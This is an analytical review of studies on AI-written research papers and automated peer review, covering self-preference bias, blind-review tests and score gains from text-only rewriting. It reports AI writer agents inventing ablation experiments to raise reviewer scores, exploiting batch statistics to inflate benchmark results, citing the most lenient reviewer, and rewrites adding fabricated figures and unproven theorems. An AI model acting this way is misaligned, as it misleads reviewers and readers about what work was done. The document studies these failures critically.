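Self-preference can also raise the score when the same model writes and reviews a paper. For this bias, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* cites *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper. The recognition finding in its title matters for blind review, because removing the author's name does not fully blind a reviewer that can recognise its own style.

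A model that rates its own papers highly isn't necessarily biased, since its papers may really be better. With two models, A and B, that each write papers and review each other's, it is possible to separate the two explanations. Let s(A, B) be the average score that reviewer A gives to papers by writer B. Then

[s(A, A) − s(A, B)] − [s(B, A) − s(B, B)]

is the sum of the two models' self-preferences. Any real difference in quality between the writers appears in both brackets and cancels, and so does any difference in how harsh the reviewers are. If A gives its own papers 6.5 and B's papers 5.5, while B gives both sets 6.0, the two self-preferences add up to one point. The calculation can't detect a preference that both models share for machine-written text over human text. Detecting that requires human papers in the comparison, which *LLM-REVal* includes.

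When a model revises a draft that it wrote itself, its preference for its own writing raises the scores before and after revision by about the same amount, so the bias mostly cancels out of the score gain. When it revises a human draft, the bias inflates the gain because more of the text becomes the model's own.

### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

Human reviewers who don't know which papers are AI-generated avoid the problem of a model judging its own work. In 2025, with permission from ICLR's leadership, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". The workshop is about the limitations of deep learning and welcomes negative results. The reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

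The AI Scientist wrote every word of the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. The team gave the system the workshop's theme and filtered its output at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and that the formatting was correct. According to Sakana AI's own account, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team chose the three papers it thought best, allowing for diversity, and encouraged the system to repeat their experiments several times.

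One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two papers fell short of that threshold. The successful paper reported that a method for helping neural networks generalise to new combinations of familiar parts had not worked as hoped. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never made a final decision on it. They told the team that they would very probably have accepted it, though Sakana AI acknowledges that they could still have rejected it.

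The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one will get in 97% of the time, and no more than one will get in 22% of the time. One acceptance in three is therefore unremarkable for average workshop papers. The same is true for much weaker ones, because if each had a 20% chance, at least one of the three would still get in 49% of the time. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well at such a venue.

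Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering affected only the cost, since the system would have produced the same three papers without it, along with others. They are right about the three papers, but one in three is not an estimate of the system's success rate, because the papers that people discarded would probably have done worse. The test shows that the system can produce a paper that blind reviewers consider good enough for a workshop, at least when people pick out the promising attempts.

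The team also reviewed the three papers themselves and inspected the code. They concluded that one met the standard for a workshop and none met the standard for the main conference. Among other mistakes, one paper credited the LSTM, a type of neural network, to a 2016 book instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the papers were "okay but not great" and that the reasoning did not fit together well across a whole paper.

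### Newer models and higher scores

Yamada and colleagues make the broader claim that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models. They base this on the Automated Reviewer's scores, which rose with the models' release dates (p < 0.00001) and also when the system could try more experiments per paper. With recent models, the average paper scored close to the reviewer's borderline for a workshop. Yamada and colleagues take this as a strong sign that future versions will be substantially more capable.

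The tiny p-value shows that the trend in scores isn't due to chance, but not whether it reflects better papers or biased scoring. Newer models probably run better experiments, but they probably also write more convincingly about bad ones. The Automated Reviewer runs on an OpenAI model, so self-preference could raise the scores of any papers written by OpenAI models. The reviewer is about as accurate as a human committee on past ICLR papers, but this doesn't rule out bias in the trend, because human papers don't differ from one another in the way that an old language model's papers differ from a new one's.

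Blinded human readers could test the claim by comparing papers that old and new models wrote on the same topics. The workshop reviewers couldn't make that comparison, because all three papers they saw came from the same version of the system. The claim is still plausible, because Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations and experimental errors among the system's common failures, and a model that writes better code should make fewer of both.

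### A conference for AI authors and AI reviewers

A much larger set of AI-led papers went through review at Agents4Science, a virtual conference held in October 2025 and described in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi and colleagues, *Nature Biotechnology*, 2025). *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025) calls it the first venue to require AI authorship. People could take part in the research, but the AI system had to contribute enough to be the equivalent of the lead author.

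According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I.*, the conference received 315 submissions. A panel of AI reviewers cut them to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48 to present. One of the three papers that won awards for outstanding work studied whether an AI agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

These numbers are weak evidence of how much the AI and human reviewers agreed. The human reviewers left out 32 of the 80 papers that the AI panel had passed, but they may have considered some of those good and not had room for them at the conference. If they judged only those 80 papers, the other 235 have no human verdict, and there is no way to tell how many good papers the AI panel rejected.

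The first cut would also lower any correlation between the AI and human scores. Suppose the correlation would have been 0.4 across all 315 submissions, with both sets of scores normally distributed. Among the top 25% by AI score, it would be only about 0.21, because those papers' AI scores vary less. A low correlation among the 80 remaining papers would therefore not prove that the AI panel had done badly. The conference published both the AI and the human reviews, so researchers can examine individual disagreements. A fair test, however, would also need human reviews of a random sample of the rejected papers.

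### Jr. AI Scientist and the invented experiments

Agents4Science rejected the papers that a University of Tokyo group had generated with an early version of its system and submitted. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes the system, which imitates a student joining a laboratory. It receives one published paper with its source text and code, looks for a limitation, proposes an improvement, and changes the code until the new method beats the original. Then it runs ablations and writes a paper. The group tested the system on three published papers, including two of the group's own.

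In the writing stage, automated reviewers comment on the draft and the writer revises it, three times in all. The reviewers come from the two versions of The AI Scientist and run on GPT-4o. Miyai and colleagues evaluated the finished papers with DeepReviewer, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on structured examples of reviewing and held out of the review-and-revision loop. On a scale from 1 to 10, it scored the group's papers well above those that other systems' developers had made public.

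| System | Papers | Average DeepReviewer score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 10 | 3.30 | 4.25 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 | 5.00 |
| Zochi, from the company Intology | 2 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | 3 | 5.75 | 6.25 |

The three papers from The AI Scientist-v2 are probably the ones submitted to the ICLR workshop, since Sakana AI published those. If so, DeepReviewer gave at most 3.25 to a paper that averaged 6.33 with human reviewers. If DeepReviewer applies the standard of a main conference, the workshop's lower standard could explain much of that gap. DeepReviewer also scored The AI Scientist-v2 below the first version, although the upward trend in the Automated Reviewer's scores would suggest the opposite. Three papers are too few to overturn that trend, but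 it is based on a single reviewer's scores.

The 5.75 for Jr. AI Scientist is an average over selected papers. The system wrote six papers for each of the three originals, and a member of the group who knew the original well read the papers, results and code before picking the best. The average for all 18 was 5.30, still the highest in the comparison.

For one original, the group chose a paper that DeepReviewer had scored at 6 over others scored at 6.25 and 6.50. They found more false numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers, so a system that kept the highest-scoring paper would have kept a less accurate one. This is only one set of six papers, but it illustrates why a reviewer that can tell good human papers from bad ones might fail to rank several AI-generated papers on the same topic.

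Miyai and colleagues then compared the three selected papers with the code and experimental results. None cited nonexistent work or used test data improperly, but some citations were irrelevant. One paper described a step that was optional in the code and that the experiments had not used. Two claimed patterns that were not visible in the figures. Two described additional experiments that the system had never run, even though its instructions prohibited this. These experiments were in the supporting analysis, not the main results, so a reader would be unlikely to notice that they were invented without checking the files.

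The review loop had encouraged such fabrications during development. When an automated reviewer commented that a paper had too few ablation studies, the writer often made some up in the next draft, and the score rose. The comment may well have been correct, but the writer had no new results to add. In the score model, the false evidence lowered q, but b rose by more. Miyai and colleagues report this observation but don't count how often it happened.

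They tried two remedies. They explicitly told the writer not to invent data when a reviewer asked for an experiment it could not provide, and they gave it the real results in a structured form, with a detailed description of each experiment. The second remedy was especially important, because the writer tended to ignore the instruction when it had too little real information. Even with both in place, the two papers with invented experiments got through.

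Other false results came from the code. One of the group's original papers is about detecting images that belong to none of the classes a model knows. The standard test program feeds the model a batch of familiar images and then a batch of unfamiliar ones. Jr. AI Scientist often raised its score by adjusting each image's result using the statistics of its batch. Because every batch contained only one kind of image, those statistics helped reveal which kind it was. The code would really produce the reported numbers, so a reviewer would need to know how the test program works to see why they were meaningless.

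The Agents4Science reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with sample ICLR reviews in their prompts. They found the early papers technically sound and clearly written, with comprehensive ablation studies. They objected that the improvements were small, the ideas incremental, the comparisons with other methods missing and the theory shallow. Miyai and colleagues accept all four criticisms, though they note that most of the papers the conference accepted had involved human help. The reviewers made sensible points about the text, but they couldn't compare it with the experimental files, so they couldn't tell whether the ablation studies were real. The AI writer had learned to invent such studies when a reviewer asked for them.

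### Experts read papers that an automated reviewer accepted

The problem occurs in more than one system. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites MLReplicate, a study by Gaddipati and colleagues in which experts reviewed ten agent-written manuscripts that an automated review pipeline had accepted. The experts flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that 37 manuscripts entered the pipeline. The pipeline therefore accepted 27% of them, about the same proportion as ICLR accepted in 2026, so the experts' findings can't be explained by the pipeline accepting nearly everything.

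The 59% is a share of reviews, not papers, so the share of papers with at least one such flag could be higher if several experts read each paper. "Unsupported" could also cover the ordinary exaggeration found in human papers, so the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same experts' reviews of human work. The experts read only accepted papers, so their reviews can't show whether the pipeline rejected any good ones.

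People can misjudge research from its description too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises experiments in which human judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on researchers' ideas higher. The judges could not tell from the text which ideas would work, even though the proposals contained no results that could have been fabricated.

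### Original authors judge agents on their own questions

Human judgement is better informed when reviewers have already worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rejected blind peer review as overstretched, random and often poor, and instead used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submission, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. The submission's authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

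R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes the two runs. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, computing credits and web access. The agents read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without help. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticised weak experimental design, unsupported conclusions and shallow use of earlier research. David Africa, one of the reviewers, thought that the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. He and another reviewer, Viet Nguyen, also found the writing so dense that it hid what the agent had done.

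The agents got automated feedback from a reviewer of their own and three outside tools, including the Stanford Reviewer and CMU Paper Reviewer. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It usually gave a weak reject, a milder rejection than the experts gave. The automated reviews also raised many of the problems the experts later identified.

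The loop failed mainly because the agents did not act on this criticism. Both continued with unpromising lines of research, and each used less than half of its budget. When the review tools disagreed, the agents relied most on the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Choosing among reviewers this way produces the same kind of bonus as choosing among drafts.

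*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports similar failures in a later run on one of the two questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the evidence is limited. The reviewers knew that the papers were AI-generated, had spent months on the same questions, and might have been hard on an approach unlike their own. R&D World adds that the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. It also notes that members of the core team are publicly associated with the view that AI is unlikely to begin rapid self-improvement soon, and one reviewer, Stephan Rabanser, belonged to that team. There was no human team for comparison, and one given six days might also have had its paper rejected. But the human reviewers' knowledge that AI wrote the papers doesn't explain why the agents' own reviewer never accepted one.

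### Reviewers that rerun the code

The most favourable verdict on AI-generated research comes from an experiment on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, each with its code and data. People set the broad directions and budgets, while the agents chose hypotheses, ran experiments and criticised each other's work. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the code as well as the manuscript, reran experiments, and found errors that were not visible in the text.

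Rerunning the code often changed the main conclusion. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that this happened in 77 of the 156 cases where agents' important criticisms led to a check against the code and data. It is unclear whether these were the conclusions of the papers or of the criticisms. Either way, a verdict based on the text was wrong in about half of these cases. These cases had all drawn serious criticism, so the rate for all 936 studies could be much lower.

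The organisers also compared 202 agent papers with similar recent human preprints. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores, out of 10, from two AI judges that were not told which papers were by agents.

| Criterion | Agent papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
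| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Neither Soha nor iXBT mentions any human check of the judges' scores. The organisers' report, published on 19 November, had not been peer reviewed. According to Soha, the laboratories themselves reported how much their people had intervened.

A general preference for machine-written text would have raised all four scores, so it can't explain this pattern by itself. The agents may really have been more rigorous. They attached code and data to every study, reported failed experiments, and could withdraw a claim when another agent found a mistake. But the judges may also have rewarded signs of rigour that language models produce easily, such as cautious conclusions and long lists of ablations. That bias would raise the scores for rigour and evidence but not those for novelty and significance.

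Miyai and colleagues' system shows how misleading those signs can be, although its papers did not have to satisfy reviewers who reran the code. The alphaXiv organisers have published the manuscripts, code, data and reviews. Scientists could therefore score a sample of the 202 papers and the matching human preprints without knowing who wrote them, and rerun the experiments behind both.

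## Experiments in which only the text is revised

Text-only revision does not change a paper's evidence. A higher score afterward could mean that the paper improved, either because it explains its work better or because its claims now fit its results. It could also mean that the writer added unsupported claims, that the new wording suits the reviewer, or that the second score was higher by chance.

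Four studies have measured score gains from text-only revision, each with different safeguards. *LLM-REVal* had three other models score the revised papers as well. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* chose its papers at random, so that papers with unluckily low first scores would not be overrepresented. Hatzel and colleagues re-scored unedited papers. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare revised papers with the originals.

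| Study | Papers revised | Rounds | Guard against chance | Check beyond the guiding reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-REVal* | 22 AI-generated and 35 human papers with low scores | Up to 5 | Significance test only | Three other models; two co-authors judged single issues |
| *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* | 60 from ICLR 2026 | 1 | Random choice of papers | Word counts; a close look at five papers |
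| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 from ACL Rolling Review | 10 | Re-scoring of unedited papers | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Papers from ICLR and NeurIPS | Up to 120 | Three readers for each pair | Blind human comparison of 364 pairs |

### AI-generated papers with predicted results

*LLM-REVal* simulates a conference at which people and an AI system both submit papers. The human papers are 100 ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. For each submission, a research agent searched the literature using the paper's keywords, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote a competing paper. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so the agent predicted the results and used those predictions in the paper.

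The review agent uses DeepSeek-R1 for every role. Three reviewers score the paper, read a reply from a simulated author, and score the paper again. An area chair adds a seventh score. The final score is the average of all seven, and 6 or more counts as acceptance.

The AI-generated papers had an average score of 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. The review agent accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. When it compared papers with the same keywords, the AI paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%. The AI papers contained no measured results, so their higher scores can't reflect better evidence.

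To see whether people shared this preference, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. The AI papers in these pairs averaged 6.5 and the human papers 5.68. The 13 annotators had graduate-level training in computer science; three were co-authors of the study, and seven had reviewed papers before. Two annotators judged each pair by ICLR's standards without knowing which was the AI paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%.

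Those percentages correspond to 17 judgements for the human paper, 10 for the AI paper and 3 ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers. It does show that the annotators disagreed with the review agent, which had favoured the AI paper in all 15 pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from selecting the pairs with the largest leads, since those are also the pairs in which noise is most likely to have helped the AI paper. On the other hand, the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise them, which may have made those papers look weaker.

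A third of the judgements still favoured a paper whose results nobody had measured. The annotators had only the text, and they couldn't tell from it that the results were unmeasured.

### Would the scores have risen anyway?

*LLM-REVal* then tested revision on the papers that had scored below 6, using 22 AI-generated papers and the 35 human papers for which the LaTeX source was available. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, revised them in response to the reviews, and the review agent scored them again. Scores rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the AI papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human papers. The study concludes that revision guided by automated reviews improves quality in both automated and human evaluations.

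Because only low scorers went through revision, some of the rise is probably regression to the mean. The AI papers started 0.42 points below the average for all AI papers. If lasting differences between papers account for 80% of the variation in scores, re-scoring the papers unedited would raise them by 0.08 points, and if they account for half, by 0.21. The human papers started 0.27 points below their average, so the corresponding rises are 0.05 and 0.14. Even if the scores were pure noise, the human papers would rise by only 0.27, so regression can't explain their whole gain. The study's significance test doesn't separate the effect of revision from regression to the mean, because both raise the average score. Re-scoring the unedited papers as a control would have separated them.

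The three other models provide a partial substitute. They scored what appear to be the same 22 AI papers before and after revision, and had no part in selecting the papers or guiding the revision.

| Reviewer | Original | Revised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (guiding) | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

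The held-out reviewers' average gain was about 0.10, a third of the guiding reviewer's. Regression to the mean should barely affect this figure, since the papers were not chosen for low scores from these models. All three held-out reviewers had also given the original papers an average above 6, the acceptance threshold, so the low scores were partly peculiar to DeepSeek-R1. Gemini's scores showed no gain, which *LLM-REVal* attributes to Gemini not having scored these papers low in the first place. This would also be expected if much of the guiding reviewer's gain came from correcting its own unlucky or idiosyncratic scores. The remaining 0.10 could be a small quality gain, a bias that the models share or, with 22 papers, chance.

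By the third round, the review agent had accepted every AI paper. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a paper left the loop as soon as its score reached 6, and the average rejected AI paper needed only 0.21 more points. Each round gave rejected papers another chance to reach 6 by luck.

About 5% of the human papers remained below 6 after five revisions. The study's scores for repeated revision show no steady improvement. The guiding reviewer's average rose from 5.49 for the originals to 5.61 for the fifth revisions, while the averages from the three other models fell by 0.06 to 0.17. These changes are too small to show that the papers got worse, but they don't suggest that five rounds of rewriting helped.

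ICLR's reviewers had given these persistent failures scores of about 5 out of 10, and ICLR 2024 accepted one of them. *LLM-REVal* suggests that the review agent is biased against critical subjects. Human papers whose abstracts contained more words such as "risk", "bias" and "limitation" tended to receive lower scores, although AI papers with more of these words received higher ones. This is only a correlation, and papers about risks differ from other papers in more than their vocabulary. If the bias is real, a writer trying to satisfy this agent would have a reason to present a negative finding more positively than the evidence allows.

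### What the human check of the revisions covered

The claim that humans confirmed a quality gain comes from a check of individual issues in the 22 AI papers. GPT-5 compared the reviews of each original with the reviews of its revision. It found 133 issues that both sets of reviews raised and 117 that only the reviews of the original raised. For each of the 117, GPT-5 extracted the relevant passages from both versions, and two co-authors judged whether the revision had dealt with the issue. An issue counted as improved only if both said it had, which happened in 81 cases.

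The study also set aside 56 of the 133 persistent issues because they called for new baselines, additional models or other practical work that rewriting could not supply. These 56 were more than a fifth of all 250 issues. The study reports that 81 of the remaining 174 issues, or 46.6%, improved. By its own counts, however, removing 56 issues from 250 leaves 194, not 174, which would make the share 41.8%. The 81 improved issues are 32% of all 250.

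A fair number of comments led to local improvements in the text, but the papers may not have improved overall. The judges saw extracted passages, so they could have missed contradictions that the revision introduced elsewhere. They were also co-authors of the study and knew from the question which passage had been revised. The papers reported predicted results, so a revision that discussed a finding in more depth was discussing something nobody had observed. The check didn't include the human-written papers, so nobody confirmed their larger gain of 0.36.

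### Scores rise after a single rewrite

A score can also rise when the writer has no criticism to work from. In a separate test, *LLM-REVal* had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain of 0.25 is about 70% of the gain from review-guided revision of papers with almost the same starting score.

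The study's measurements suggest that the review agent was rewarding prose that resembles a language model's, rather than prose that is easier to understand. The AI papers were harder to read than the human ones by the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of schooling a text requires from the length of its sentences and words. They scored 13.3 years against 11.5, and polishing moved the human papers towards the AI figure. The AI papers also repeated fewer words, and polishing reduced repetition in the human papers. Flesch–Kincaid is a crude measure, though, and ignores whether an explanation makes sense.

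*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* tested a more ambitious rewrite, which it calls "paper laundering". The researchers gave a model the LaTeX source of a paper, its automated review and its current score, and asked for a complete new version that would get a 10. The model had to keep the figures, tables and sections and stay within 5% of the original length. Each rewrite took a single request and cost about 25 cents.

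The experiment used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and tested 24 conditions, combining four versions of the rewriting prompt, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across all conditions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was significant in nearly every condition. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter for every reviewer and prompt. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which the researchers consider consistent with self-preference, since both rewriters were also GPT models.

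This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the papers were a random sample. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average change for 60 unedited papers would have a standard error of only about 0.09. Nobody asked human reviewers to score the originals and the rewrites, so the scores alone can't show whether the rewriting made the papers better or only more appealing to language models.

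### What the rewriting changed

The researchers tried to answer that question by counting the words that the rewriting added and removed. Per paper, it added 52.4 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29.4. It added 33.5 emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23.0. The researchers report these as changes of +78% and +45%, but the percentages compare additions with removals. The net increase of 23 hedging words and about 10 emphasis words is small for a conference paper.

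Word counts can't show whether a change was justified. An added "may" could make an excessive claim accurate, or it could be padding. The automated reviewer's prompt also included an instruction to reward authors who are upfront about limitations, so cautious wording might have raised the score for that reason alone.

The researchers also read the changes in five papers that had gained at least one point. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one rewrite added an ablation study with invented accuracy figures, another added a theoretical claim presented as a new theorem without a proof, and a third added a section that answered reviewers' questions with generic explanations. Another added a section on the social impact of a method for making undetectable deepfakes, which the researchers admit was reasonable.

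The five papers were chosen for their large gains, so we can't tell from them how common fabrication was across all 60. But they complicate the study's conclusion that stylistic changes are enough to game a reviewer, because some of the score gain may have come from false evidence. Rewarding false evidence is a worse failing in a reviewer than favouring certain words. The prompt had told the model to add missing comparisons and deepen the experimental analysis, although the model had no way to run experiments.

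The rewritten papers also became more alike. The researchers converted each abstract and introduction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning and style of a text, and measured how similar the papers were to one another. The average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529. The study reports 6,903 pairs, which is the number 118 documents would make, but 60 papers make only 1,770. Many pairs also share a paper, so they are not independent, and the statistical test is less reliable than it looks. Still, one would expect some convergence when the same few models rewrite every paper.

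The study addresses the objection that a clearer paper is a better paper, and accepts that AI can improve readability and grammar. But it argues that laundering takes place without human oversight and aims at the reviewer's preferences, so authors may be responsible for plagiarism or false claims that they never noticed. It also argues that even if each paper became clearer, science would lose some of the variety in how researchers present ideas.

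These are good reasons not to submit an unchecked rewrite, but the 0.45 points may still have been deserved, since a risky rewrite can also be easier to follow. Most conferences forbid hiding instructions to AI reviewers in a manuscript. Rewriting is harder to prohibit, since many conferences allow authors to use AI for writing and a rewrite that invents nothing may break no rule.

### Ten rounds compared with no revision

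Hatzel and colleagues suspected that the laundering prompt encouraged more than cosmetic changes, so they designed a loop with tighter control over the edits. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, served as reviewer, editor and critic. In each of ten rounds, the editor chose one type of edit from a fixed list, such as clarifying a statement or restructuring the text, and proposed a change. The critic then checked that the edit was of a permitted type and that the passage it replaced was in the paper. If the edit failed either check, the paper went into the next round unchanged.

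They ran the loop with three editing prompts. The constrained prompt allowed only superficial edits. The default prompt closely followed the laundering prompt but left out the instructions that could lead to deeper changes. It did not prohibit such changes. The adversarial prompt allowed the editor to do whatever would get the paper accepted, including inventing evidence. As a baseline, the reviewer scored each unedited paper ten times.

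| Setting | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited papers | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |
| Constrained | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |

Cohen's d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and a value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Hatzel and colleagues tested many combinations, so they required a p-value below 0.001. Across all 984 papers, only the constrained edits met that standard.

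The study's headline result is that constrained editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any edits. The balance between rises and falls is clearer evidence of an effect. The scores of unedited papers were about equally likely to rise or fall, while with constrained editing, the share of papers that rose was 14 percentage points larger than the share that fell. If every change was half a point, the smallest possible step on this 1-to-5 scale, the average gain was about 0.07 points. This assumption is rough but fits the reported effect size.

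This reviewer was also less stable than the other open models. With the review prompt used in the loop, at least one score differed across three runs for 79% of papers.

Papers that the conference had rejected gained more than accepted ones. Constrained editing raised 42% of the rejected papers' scores and lowered 19%. The effect size was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for accepted papers. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because the groups are based on human decisions, not on Qwen's first scores. The scores of unedited rejected papers also fell slightly more often than they rose. The rejected papers may have had more presentation problems to fix, or more room to rise on the scale.

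In the adversarial condition, invented evidence had a significant effect only on rejected papers, where the effect size was 0.24. This surprised Hatzel and colleagues, who had expected it to raise scores the most. They suggest that the invented material made the papers inconsistent, or that the model's safety training made it reluctant to fabricate.

The editor's choices only partly support the second suggestion. It avoided the options to change reported numbers or invent proof, but it almost always chose to describe additional experiments, baselines or ablations, an option that explicitly allowed for work nobody had done. So it would fabricate, but vaguely. A reviewer might well be unimpressed by an experiment that appears in the methods section without results. Miyai and colleagues saw scores rise when their writer invented whole ablation studies, which would have looked more complete.

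### Why the rewriting studies disagree

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, one rewrite raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. Hatzel and colleagues found no significant effect after ten rounds with a prompt modelled on that rewrite. The results differ more in size than in direction. The default prompt produced slightly more rises than falls, and its p-value of 0.012 would pass the usual 5% threshold. But even the constrained edits gained only about 0.07 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which is roughly 0.15 on a 1-to-10 scale and a third of the gain from the single rewrite.

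The amount of rewriting is probably one reason. Laundering rewrote the whole paper, while the loop made at most ten separate edits, and fewer if the critic rejected some. If reviewers respond to a paper's general style, a handful of edits would influence them much less than a complete rewrite.

The instructions also differed. The laundering prompt included instructions to add missing comparisons and deeper analysis, and the rewrites that people inspected contained invented ablations. Hatzel and colleagues removed the instructions that could lead to such additions, and the effect mostly disappeared. This suggests that some of the 0.45 came from apparent substance rather than style, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be conclusive.

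The writers also differed in capability. Laundering worked better with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.1, so the rewriter's skill matters, and Qwen3.6-35B is a much smaller model. The scoring scales may also have contributed. The reviewers of the laundered papers could record a slight improvement because they scored to one decimal place. The loop's reviewer scored in half-point steps, so a slight improvement would often leave its score unchanged.

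None of these differences explains why the constrained prompt worked better than the default one. Both prompts listed the same edits and mostly produced clarifications, but the constrained one led to more restructuring. Restructuring can help a reader follow an argument, so the better result might reflect a real gain in clarity. Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell, because neither people nor a second model reviewed the edited papers. Running the original laundering prompt through Qwen's loop, and the constrained prompt through a single GPT rewrite, would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the models.

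### Revision towards predicted citations

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted a guiding score that predicted a paper's influence instead of imitating reviewers. Their data covered 26,707 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2023 and 2025, with Semantic Scholar's counts of "influential" citations, which engage with a paper rather than just mention it.

A language model first proposed a rubric, a list of questions such as whether the problem is clear and whether the results support the claims. A second model scored every paper on each question. A statistical model then predicted the number of citations from those scores. It was a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than simple random events would. In its usual form,

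ln E[y] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k

where y is the number of citations and x₁ to x_k are the scores on the k questions. The system kept the rubric with the lowest prediction error, asked for modifications, and repeated the process up to 200 times. One of the resulting rubrics has more than 60 questions.

With OpenAI's o3, the final rubric had an average error of 1.92 citations, compared with nearly 5.0 for predictions from human review scores and 5.3 for always predicting the average. The 5.3 is inconsistent with the data's average of 2.07 citations per paper. Because citation counts can't be negative, always predicting the average gives an error of at most twice the average, or 4.14 here. The figures must therefore come from different counts or different papers. If 2.07 is the right average for the test papers, predicting zero citations for every paper would give an error of 2.07, barely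 worse than the rubric. The evidence that the rubric predicts influence is thus weaker than it appears from the comparison with human reviewers.

In the revision stage, a writer received the rubric scores and comments, then proposed changes as blocks of text to find and replace. The system kept the best-scoring version and continued from there, for up to 120 iterations. The prompt included an instruction not to alter experimental results, and the software blocked any edit to a table. Blocking edits is a stronger safeguard than an instruction alone, but it didn't cover numbers or descriptions of methods in the running text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the revisions could have introduced inaccuracies.

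Rubric scores rose a great deal. With o3 as the underlying model, they rose by 3.33 points for papers with borderline human scores, 2.98 for clear rejects and 1.67 for clear accepts. But the same score guided the revisions, and because it is noisy, choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the gain. The score was also the plain average of all the rubric questions rather than the citation count predicted by the regression, so it could rise without the predicted count rising.

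Zhao and colleagues conclude that their system mainly fixes presentation flaws, because borderline papers ended with higher scores than clear rejects. But the borderline papers also started with higher scores, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro they gained less than the clear rejects (2.86 against 3.34). Revising the text can't repair a failed experiment, yet it raised the scores of papers with fundamental problems about as much as those of nearly acceptable papers.

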